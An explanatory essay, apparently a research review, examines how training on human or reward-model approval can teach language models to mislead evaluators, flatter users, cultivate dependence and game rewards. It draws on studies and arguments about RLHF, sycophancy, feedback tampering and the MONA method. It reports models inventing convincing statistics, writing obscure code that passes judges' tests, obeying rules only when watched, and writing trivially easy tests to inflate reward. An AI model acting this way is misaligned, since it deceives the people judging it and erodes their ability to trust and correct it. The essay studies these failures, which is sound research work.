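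The judges' comments suggest how the models did it. Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for instance by defending one option and then choosing the other. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including economic statistics that one judge cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so judges had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its code was clear enough that judges could easily find the mistake.

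Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. This kind of detector had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. It did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained programming model. That would fit a model that had learned persuasive habits without representing them as deception, but one failed detector is weak evidence about what a model represents.

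### What the grader never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. As in the published results, the reward model's scores rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

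Chandna and colleagues found the likely cause in the code, which cut each story off after about 480 tokens before the model read it. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full text, so its judgment is reasonably trustworthy. The reward model didn't receive even a shortened story, and scored each argument based only on the question and the two possible answers.

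A grader in that position catches a false claim about the story only if it sounds wrong, and a model that has not read the relevant part cannot learn to be right, so training could improve almost nothing except persuasiveness. Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the grader and the model, switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts, and had it give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

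Chandna and colleagues blame the original failure entirely on the missing text, but their control experiment suggests there was another cause. They kept the newer model and the reasoning step but cut the text as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return. So the missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the lack of a reasoning step must also have contributed to that pattern. They did not test which, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

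Their reanalysis also leaves much of the original study untested. They did not repeat the human part, so they cannot say how often people would have accepted the corrected model's wrong answers. They did not retrain with the other reward model for reading, which also never saw the stories, though they expect it to have the same flaw. For programming, they ran only small checks, which showed that the study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read. But the programming grader did run tests on every program, and it resembled what human judges do. The criticism therefore does the least damage to the finding that people went from accepting 29.6% of wrong programs to accepting 47.9%.

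Wen's team replied that the limits were part of the design. They said that a person with little time can't check a long article either, and that human judges in earlier work on these passages had not seen the full text. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper mentions neither limit, and that the earlier judges had other help in telling whether an argument was right. Wen's team also said that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies outside the leading laboratories may not be able to afford anything else. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

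The reply has a point about human raters. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about fifteen minutes at an ordinary speed, and they had three. Still, a hurried reader who has the passage can look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model never could. Hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer the question is harder to defend, and a developer who noticed this would treat it as a fault and fix it.

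Overall, the dispute supports the narrow view. The size of the original effect on the reading task is weak evidence about well-run RLHF. What the grader and the model could see made a very large difference, since restoring the text turned a model that could only guess into one that was right nearly three times in four. One result fits the narrow view less well, because the trained model fooled human readers more often even though they had the passage. Persuasive habits learned from a grader that couldn't see the story therefore carried over to people who could. The transfer was modest, since the task and the style of argument stayed the same, but it means a model can use habits rewarded by one evaluator on others.

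### Evaluators with help

The main objection to relying on better grading is that evaluators will always miss something, and will miss a larger share as models take on work that people can't follow. Cotra's argument implies that training will still reward models for exploiting every remaining gap.

Part of the answer is that evaluators can discourage lying without checking every claim. In the rent example, catching 31% of lies was enough as long as the model could not tell which claims would go unchecked. A rater who picks 40% of answers at random and checks every claim in them catches lies about rents as often as lies about sums, so the model no longer benefits from lying about either. This also takes less effort than checking every sum and none of the rents. But random checks work only if the claims can be verified given enough time and the model can't tell when a check is coming.

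For harder claims, evaluators need help. Wen and colleagues report that researchers have tried breaking a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, having a model critique the work, and having two models debate in front of a judge. In a debate, inventing a statistic is risky for a debater because the opponent gains by exposing it. Results on debate have been mixed. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that a two-turn debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Wen and colleagues note that, apart from a 2022 study of model-written critiques by Saunders and colleagues, most work on helping evaluators has not tested whether the help works on subtle errors that mislead people.

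The corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues is a recent example of assisted judging, though the judge was a reward model, not a person. The reward model received the full story and a mark on each quotation showing whether the words appeared in the text, and it was told to distrust any quotation that did not. A model judged this way gains little from inventing a quotation. The rise to 72% accuracy came from all the changes together, so nobody knows how much the quotation check added. The check would also miss real quotations taken out of context, which also misled the judges in Wen and colleagues' study.

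To test a grader that makes no mistakes, Wen and colleagues retrained their models with reward only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than they did after ordinary RLHF. On the programming task, judges also became more confident, and their confidence better matched how often they were right. On the reading task, the explanations became less convincing because training didn't reward good ones, and judges more often said they were unsure. Grading answers perfectly can therefore make it harder for people to recognize correct ones.

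Automated help also misses things, and AI judges have already failed to filter manipulative conversations out of training data. Help of any kind also assumes that the evaluator wants the truth and only lacks information. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real and has caused trouble in products trained on user feedback. The baker may know that nobody has checked the rent and still give the encouraging answer a thumbs up. Showing her more of the work would not change that rating. A developer would need to have someone else judge the answer, or ask her again after she has seen a year's accounts.

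## The case that outside approval does not build a human desire for esteem

Many people care about being well thought of even when nobody can reward them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies human motivation, attributes this to a reward signal inside the brain, which he calls Approval Reward. He argues that rewarding a machine from outside would produce a different and more dangerous motive. If he is right, training on approval could lead an AI system to seek influence over its evaluators without giving it anything like a person's wish to be admired. Language models already seek approval, but he thinks they learned this by imitating people.

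### A reward for being liked

Byrnes treats the brain as a learning system whose built-in reward function makes pain bad, eating when hungry good, and so on for dozens of other things. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes four social rewards. Sympathy Reward makes people want their friends to be happy, and Schadenfreude Reward makes them want their enemies to suffer. The other two apply when someone they are thinking about is also thinking about them. Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights with their enemies, and Approval Reward makes them want their friends and idols to think well of them.

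Suppose the baker gives a loaf to a friend whose taste she admires. Approval Reward fires most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other, so the baker feels good if her friend looks delighted and bad if her friend grimaces. The signal then spreads to similar situations. When she kneads dough alone, she pictures her friend tasting the bread and feels a fainter version of the same pleasure. Byrnes guesses that people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that they feel it as pride.

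Byrnes derives several motives from this one signal. If the baker does something that pleases the friend, she learns to seek credit and avoid blame, which can make her more helpful but can also lead her to sugar-coat bad news. If the friend is simply glad to see her, she learns to want to be liked and admired, which is the desire for prestige. She also learns to live as the people she admires think she should. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds. He traces dominance to a separate drive to feel feared.

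This is all a hypothesis. Byrnes places the circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but nobody has identified the groups of neurons it would need. One reader also objected that the hypothesis is better at explaining why people follow norms than why they punish others for breaking them. If nobody yet punished dishonesty, punishing it would not mark a person as honest, so it would win no approval. Byrnes replied that punishment could have begun as ordinary anger at people who got in the way. Once onlookers had learned that people get angry about what they dislike, anger at a liar would win approval from anyone who valued honesty. The reply is plausible, but it means Approval Reward cannot explain punishment without at least one other drive.

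### A button the robot cannot see

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025) describes someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes predicts that, rather than pride in following the rules, the robot would acquire something more like a "desire to be noticed following the rules", with a "sociopathic, deceptive, ruthless undercurrent". The button has to be secret because he expects that a robot that could see it would want it pressed and would eventually seize it. Turner denied that a robot trained with a button would have such a motive, but he limited his claim to systems that don't plan ahead, and Byrnes is thinking of ones that do.

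His reason, set out in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025), is that punishing a system for lying looks the same as punishing it for getting caught. Suppose the robot has 100 chances to break a rule and its owner is watching for 80 of them. A robot that always follows the rules earns 80 presses, and so does one that follows them only when she is watching. If breaking the rules the other 20 times helps with anything else that earns reward, the rule-breaker earns more in total.

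Developers could stage opportunities to misbehave and punish the system whenever it takes one. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doubts it would change what the system wants. A prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes will still walk out if the guards are gone and the door is open. The punishments taught him which attempts fail but did not reduce his desire to leave.

On Byrnes's account, Approval Reward avoids this problem because it responds to a person's own thoughts. If the baker considers selling yesterday's bread as fresh, she imagines her friend's reaction, and the plan feels bad before she has done anything anyone could see. A reward model, by contrast, can respond only to what the AI wrote. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist", meaning that they depend only on visible actions and the state of the world.

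This kind of signal can also change what people want to want. A system without it has no reason to disapprove of its own desires, because wanting something helps it get that thing. But a person can want a cigarette and be ashamed of wanting it. Byrnes thinks people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends and idols if those friends and idols could read their minds.

He developed the argument mainly for future systems that learn and plan as brains do, and he exempted RLHF as practised in 2025. He thought RLHF added little to a model's abilities, and that training on short exchanges gave a model little reason to make long-term plans. He worried more about training on checkable problems. Models trained that way had already lied and cheated, and he expected more of this training to dilute the good behaviour that models had copied from people.

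The contrast between inner and outer reward is also less sharp for a language model than for the robot. A model trained on human conversations may already have something like the thought "she would be disappointed if I lied". Approval can strengthen that thought as easily as "she will check this", because both lead to the same honest answer. Byrnes's argument implies that training will eventually favor thoughts about checking, since only they let the model gain approval from lies that nobody notices. This depends on how well the model can tell when a lie will go unnoticed.

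### How well the human desire holds up

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward still works, at least slightly and in the short term, on people who are sure that nobody will find out, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which someone did. Similarly, a person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside stays uneasy even though she knows it can't escape. But Byrnes expects people to break norms more often when they are confident of getting away with it.

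Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that people punish wrongdoers even in one-off anonymous encounters because they often assume, as a rule of thumb, that their reputation is at stake. If such a rule can explain good conduct in private, people may not need a special reward for imagined approval. A model that evaluators score on nearly everything it does might then learn a similar rule from outside reward alone, though the rule would be fragile if the model could recognise when it was not being scored.

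People can also protect the good feeling without earning it. Byrnes lists several ways, such as ignoring a critic, treating him as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believing he is pleased. Someone whose friends dislike her interests may drift away and find friends who share them. Byrnes gives two explanations for why powerful people gather flatterers. They have the most freedom to choose their company, and their subordinates also have Approval Reward, which responds most strongly to important people. Byrnes considers himself unusually frank, but he reports a strong pull to please the few famous people he admires and has met.

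A real desire for esteem can therefore lead a person to replace their judges instead of improving their conduct. An AI system with the same desire might do the same, and Byrnes says he has strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in a powerful AI. One of his readers reported replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with an invented character, and then feeling proud of selfish acts. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that someone might tamper with even an internal judge.

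A system without Approval Reward could still pursue prestige. Byrnes believes sociopaths have very little Approval Reward, and that some of them still seek prestige as a means to something else. His theory therefore gives no reason to expect AI systems to be uninterested in prestige. It predicts that they would stop pursuing it when it stopped being useful, much as Christiano and Cotra expect.

### Whether evolution aimed people at status

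If people have a built-in desire for esteem, evolution produced it without understanding what esteem is. Researchers who worry about AI often cite contraception as a warning about such blind processes, because natural selection gave people a desire for sex that they kept after learning to prevent pregnancy. Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, replied that the process worked for status. People recognise status whether it takes the form of money, technical skill or military success, and some plan for decades to gain it in careers that did not exist when the desire evolved.

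Readers objected that "status" is loose enough to cover almost anything, including building up a video-game character or following Taylor Swift. Tyre had raised a similar doubt in a footnote, suggesting that we may give the name "status" to whichever ancestral goals survived in modern societies, in which case we are defining the goal to fit the result. A later reviewer supported the objection by noting that grooming marks rank in some primates, but that learning this had not made the reviewer want to be groomed. Other readers thought that people might learn to seek status during their lives because it helps with nearly every other goal.

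Byrnes doubted that people needed a concept of status. A boy might want to sit with the popular children at lunch and dream of becoming a film star without having a concept that connects the two. Evolution would only have had to make both imagined futures attractive, perhaps because other people like him in both.

Tyre later called the post badly written and restated it as a narrower claim, that evolution can sometimes turn an abstract concept into a long-term goal. He added that this doesn't show that alignment is easy. The claim responds to people who argue that evolution could never have made humans want something as abstract as passing on their genes, because it can attach desires only to things close to the senses, such as a sweet taste. Men's sexual preferences fit that argument, since a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile usually still finds her attractive. Status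 fits it badly, because its signs vary from one subculture to the next and people seek it on internet forums where they never see each other's faces.

In reply, Byrnes agreed that the desire reaches beyond the senses but thought it must start with them, when people meet face to face. In his account, the brain uses overlapping concepts for "I am happy" and "you are happy", a reward signal can make use of that overlap, and the reward then spreads to similar situations such as online praise. He thinks this mechanism works for some social goals but not for arbitrary concepts such as genetic fitness. He also suggested that people might become addicted to flattering digital friends, which could give them approval without status.

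Tyre's claim makes it more plausible that training could produce a system that plans to gain standing, even if nobody designing the training had standing in mind. Byrnes's account makes a humanlike version much less likely, because that would require a reward based on the system's thoughts, and he says nobody yet knows how to build the right reward. If the critics are right that we named the target afterwards, training might leave a model pursuing something related to approval that nobody could have described in advance.

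Evolution had to build a desire for status into brains that might have no concept of prestige at birth, whereas a language model has learned that concept from text before anyone rates its answers. Training would only have to attach a motive to the existing concept, so the difficulty of building this desire into a brain is weak evidence that it would be difficult in a model.

### Sycophancy before anyone rates an answer

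According to Byrnes, today's models act to some extent as if they had Approval Reward because they learn by imitating people, who do have it. He takes no position on whether more capable models will still act this way. If imitation is the main cause, sycophancy should appear before developers train a model on anyone's preferences, and that training should add fairly little. Sycophancy is a narrow measure, since a model can agree with people without wanting their admiration, but researchers have tracked it through each stage of training.

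Early results conflicted. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with opinions a user had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Those models had learned from text written before ChatGPT existed, so they can't have copied the habit from ChatGPT. In 2023, however, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy. The same year, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in commercial assistants and showed that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. Many researchers concluded that preference training was the main cause.

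Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested that conclusion on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3), whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. One test counted how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user argued against it. Another, taken from Perez and colleagues, counted how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, so that 50% would be neutral. The last measured how often it flattered people who asked for personal advice, avoided telling them what to do, or accepted a doubtful premise. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

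| Test | After pretraining | After worked examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters or spares people seeking advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. Earlier training on worked examples of questions and answers had a far larger effect, adding about 31 points on personal advice. One of the biggest later increases came after preference training, when a final stage of training on checkable problems raised the rate at which OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

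Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity that goes with sycophancy and measured how strongly each set of training data produced it. Preferred answers produced it more strongly than rejected ones in all three model families, so preference training did push towards sycophancy. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many worked examples as preference pairs, and in each family the four data sets that produced the pattern most strongly all consisted of worked examples.

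*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps explain why preference training raises sycophancy in some models and lowers it in others. Sycophancy rises when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. Suppose the model has learned by imitation to flatter the baker 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the evaluators' preferences lead training to favour flattering answers over the rest by an average factor of 1.2, the odds become 1.8 to 1 and the model flatters her 64% of the time. If their preferences produce a factor of 0.8 instead, the share falls to 55%.

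Preference training can still have a large effect on particular behaviours. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training, whereas scores on Yang and colleagues' tests had risen by only 2 to 4 points. Some of OLMo 3's preference data favours a stronger model's answers over a weaker one's. Training on those pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the full data set, while pairs judged by a GPT model produced less than half the full data set's effect. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models. The more sycophantic the favoured model was relative to the other, the more sycophantic the trained model became. Much of the apparent effect of approval therefore came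 from the trained model learning another model's behaviour.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement to a measurement problem. Whether a model changes its answer depends both on how strongly the user's claim moves it and on how firmly it held the answer. Suppose a pretrained model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 8 to 1. A claim that divides those odds by 10 makes it switch. If later training raises the odds to 100 to 1, even a claim that divides them by 20 leaves the answer unchanged. The model would seem less sycophantic although the user's influence over it had doubled.

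Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to that of a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons in each family on four sets of questions, the pretrained and released models agreed on which source to give more weight in 196 of 200 cases. Merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it, so part of the effect isn't deference.

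The models behaved differently when a user objected to an answer they had already given by saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The pretrained models abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of confidence. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had low confidence in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. In Tülu 3 this tendency was strongest after training on worked examples, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2 it grew at every stage of training. The pretrained models in Yang and colleagues' study abandoned their answers much more often, but there the user also offered reasons and citations, which a model might treat as evidence.

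Deference to what a user claims fits Byrnes's explanation well. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which a suggested answer began to sway OLMo 2 very early in pretraining, within the first few billion words or word-pieces. Backing down when a user simply objects fits less well, because models that have imitated only general text seldom do it. The Tülu 3 models learned it from worked examples, which is still imitation, but of the polite assistant that developers wanted the model to become.

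Those examples complicate the comparison because larger commercial models, already trained on approval, wrote many of them. A small model that copies them may be learning indirectly what raters rewarded. Yang and colleagues could not measure this because the companies don't publish their training data. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train a model only on text from before chatbots and on examples written by people, then test it before and after preference training. In 2022, Perez and colleagues came close to the first half of that experiment when they tested pretrained models, which already agreed with their users.

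## When training pays a model to change its evaluator

Further training strengthens a model's flattery only if flattery raises the score that training uses, regardless of where the model first picked it up. The same goes for changing the people who give the scores. A single reply can affect the rating it gets, the user's mood for the rest of the conversation, and what she expects from chatbots a year later. Whether training rewards the model for changing her depends on which of these effects it credits to the reply.

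### Which effects training counts

In the simplest case, a model persuades its evaluator that the answer in front of her is good. It claims to have checked local rents, and the baker believes it and gives the answer a thumbs up. Her rating applies to the same answer that persuaded her, so training rewards the persuasion directly.

A model can also change a user over a conversation. Suppose an early reply tells the baker that her critics don't understand her and that this chatbot does. She may rate that reply no higher than plain advice, but trust every later reply more and so rate those higher. Training rewards the early reply for raising later ratings only if it counts them towards that reply's score, as it does when developers optimise the total rating over a conversation.

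Other changes last until the company trains its next model. Suppose thousands of users spend months with a chatbot and come to expect reassurance, and the company then trains a new version on their ratings. Nothing rewarded the old version for shaping their tastes, but the new one learns from people whose standards have shifted. If the company instead tries several versions and keeps the one with the happiest users after some months, it selects for whatever effects that version had on its users, including changes in what they expect.

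Some developers already use signals related to whether users come back. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love Reaction", which correlates with long-term retention. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with users' actual reaction rate. Developers can therefore use it to help decide which changes to release, but on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

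A frozen reward model, whose parameters stay fixed while it scores answers, can reward an assistant for making the current answer persuasive but not for changing the evaluator, provided that each episode is one prompt and one answer. Its score depends only on the text it receives. If the assistant writes "only I understand you" during training, no person reads it, so nobody becomes dependent on the assistant. The phrase may still score well because it resembles answers that raters liked, so the assistant could learn to say things that make real users dependent, even though training gives no extra reward for the dependence itself.

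Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons of the assistant's own answers before freezing it, which gives the assistant another way to influence its evaluator. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that this can amplify a bias without changing any rater's mind. The researchers deliberately trained a model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, preferred the better answers, but in pairs with similar content it chose the answer without "AI" 79% of the time. The comparisons didn't record why an answer had won, and the reward model gave the answer containing "AI" the higher score in 77% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. When the two kinds of answer were equally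 good, the word didn't spread. Ordinary models may have weaker links between quality and bias than this one.

### The price of dependence

Suppose a model can answer the baker in two ways. Honest help earns approval of 0.6 now and 0.6 later. Cultivating dependence earns 0.5 now, because she finds the reply a little evasive, and 0.9 later, because she has come to rely on the chatbot and stopped asking anyone else. If training gives later approval a weight of w, the totals are:

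honest help: 0.6 + 0.6w

dependence: 0.5 + 0.9w

Dependence earns 0.1 less approval than honesty now and 0.3 more later. If later approval has weight w, dependence scores higher overall when w is above one third. Honesty scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5, when only present approval counts, but dependence scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2, when later approval counts in full.

Later approval can pass that threshold even when training discounts the future heavily, because it may arrive many times. Suppose the conversation continues indefinitely and each reply counts for a fraction γ of the one before it. The total weight on later approval is then γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds one third when γ exceeds one quarter. A method that counted each reply at only 30% of the previous one would therefore still favour dependence.

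Ignoring later approval doesn't necessarily remove the habit, though. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation, inspired by population genetics, for how fast a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning:

change in log-odds ∝ advantage in reward × share × (1 − share)

Here the share is the proportion of answers that show the behaviour. Cultivating dependence has a negative advantage when only present reward counts, so training makes it rarer. But a way of cultivating dependence that didn't lower present reward would have an advantage of about zero. Training would leave it as common as it was, so a model that had learned it by imitating people would keep it.

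### Feedback tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use "feedback tampering" to mean an agent influencing how people train or update its reward function. They distinguish this from tampering with the information that the reward function receives. Teaching the baker to distrust anyone who raises doubts is like feedback tampering, while misleading her about her rent is like tampering with the information.

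They study both with causal influence diagrams, which use squares for an agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can earn reward by changing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. In the baker's conversation, one path runs from an early reply, through her standards, to her rating of a later reply. If training doesn't use the later rating to adjust the early reply, that path no longer ends in a reward, and the model gains nothing by changing her standards for later replies.

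A path is necessary for an incentive but not sufficient. In the baker example, there is a path whenever the weight is above zero, but training favors dependence only when the weight is above one third.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, she corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for each item between +1 and −1. An agent that maximises total reward makes both rewards positive and collects both rocks and diamonds.

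One remedy is to have the agent judge all future events by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a more generous one. But if the agent foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow its current reward function, it has no reason to interfere with the correction and ends up gathering diamonds. Another remedy uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, so anything she says after being manipulated doesn't count.

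These remedies assume that the reward function, or the feedback behind it, affects the world only through the agent's actions. That may be true of a computer program but is rarely true of a person's standards. If the baker learns to distrust her accountant, she also stops calling him, and the model may benefit from that even if her new standards never enter its score. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not fully hold in many settings.

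### Learners that should not look ahead

Giving later reward no weight should stop a learner from sacrificing present reward for it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether it does. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as though it didn't. In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

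| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. It represents cultivating dependence, since the agent gives up reward now to make later reward easier to get. An agent trained to maximize only its current reward should always defect.

Ordinary learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate started the next round in a better position, so they scored higher and were copied. Cooperation often spread, especially in large populations with frequent replacement, even though each learner was still trained only on its immediate reward. A company that keeps whichever chatbot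 has the most satisfied users after several months could produce the same effect.

Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings, failed without any such selection in three of five runs, where the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because the agent tended to repeat its moves, most of its cooperation followed cooperation, which earns 0, and most of its defection followed defection, which earns −0.5. It therefore credited its current move with reward that its previous move had produced. A chatbot could benefit from a similar mistake if it mostly flattered users it had already won over, because their high ratings would make each new piece of flattery look more effective than it was.

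Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner made a sacrifice, another got the benefit. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests, but it did not work well in a simulated news service. There, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the service better at predicting clicks, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster. Only learners with more than 60% accuracy produced this extra change, which suggests that weaker learners can't take advantage of changes in users. The simulation shows how a training method can increase such changes, but it doesn't measure how easily real readers change, because the researchers built the simulated users to be changeable.

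### Whose standard to use

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model people's changing standards mathematically. In their model, each person has a cognitive state, which includes beliefs, preferences and emotions, and the reward for an event can depend on that state.

In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one reduces the system's reward by 100 but also turns him into a believer, and after that each one adds 100. If the system maximises the approval Bob gives at each moment, converting him becomes worthwhile at the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where an action can permanently move a person from one of two cognitive states to the other. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, the change becomes optimal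 over a long enough horizon. This result applies to the baker if her dependence is permanent, because the average reward is 0.9 with dependence and 0.6 without it. A larger initial loss of reward would only delay the point at which making her dependent becomes worthwhile.

Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next click will recommend it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

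A developer could instead judge everything by the person's original standard, for example by fitting a reward model once and then freezing it. Making Bob easier to please then earns no reward. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when developers fit the reward model, it will reward keeping him that way, and even persuading him again if he changes his mind. A frozen reward model can also reward changing a person when training covers many steps, if the change leads to something the original standard scores highly. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves this ambition turns him into someone who dislikes the result.

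Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits influence that people might reject or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer the result to being left alone. Under this objective, the system can do nothing for Bob, because Bob the sceptic and Bob the believer disagree about conspiracy theories.

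This work shows which behaviour would score best, but not whether training would produce it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried training on conversations of up to ten steps with simulated users. They saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with training on one or two steps, and attributed this to unstable training. Better methods for training on long conversations might therefore make such influence more common, even if the reward stayed the same.

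### Known users and anonymous raters

A biased evaluator can sustain bad behaviour without changing. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) models two populations of AI systems that compete for a human judge's preference. Each system is either aligned or misaligned. If two competitors differ, the judge usually picks the aligned one, and if they behave alike, her choice depends on which population she favours. Mattsson reports that both populations become aligned unless the judge strongly favours one of them, in which case one population settles on alignment and the other on misalignment.

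The published payoffs support a slightly different result. Suppose the judge chooses wrongly 10% of the time when competitors differ, and picks her favourite 95% of the time when they behave alike. Against a misaligned rival, a favoured system wins 90% of the time if it is aligned and 95% if it is misaligned, so alignment isn't stable. The populations instead cycle around a point where about 94% of the favoured systems and 6% of the others are aligned. The judge's fixed bias still keeps many systems misaligned, although none of them has influenced her.

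A model must know something about a person to exploit a weakness that only some people have. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tactics that work on average. Users, however, reveal things about themselves in what they write, and a chatbot with a memory may also have their past conversations.

Suppose a manipulative reply raises the rating by 0.4 with one person in ten and lowers it by 0.1 with everyone else. If raters are anonymous, using this reply changes the average rating by 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.05, so training discourages it. If the model can recognise the susceptible tenth and use the reply only on them, the average rises by 0.04. Williams and colleagues found that models could learn this kind of targeting from simulated users. Known users also come back, which gives a model time to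 benefit from changing them.

Paid raters lose some of the protection of anonymity when they chat with the model before judging it, because the conversation reveals something about them. An automated grader may also be anonymous, but it has the same weaknesses every time.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train a model on long tasks without rewarding it for setting up its own later scores. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise:

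reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be

The overseer makes this forecast without seeing how things turn out. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value the overseer can recognise. In a causal influence diagram, an action has a path to the overseer's forecast but none to future rewards.

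Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward first for correct tests, then for each test its code passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its code could easily pass. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on proper tests it had never seen. With MONA, which used the same scoring, the model earned less reward but wrote better code.

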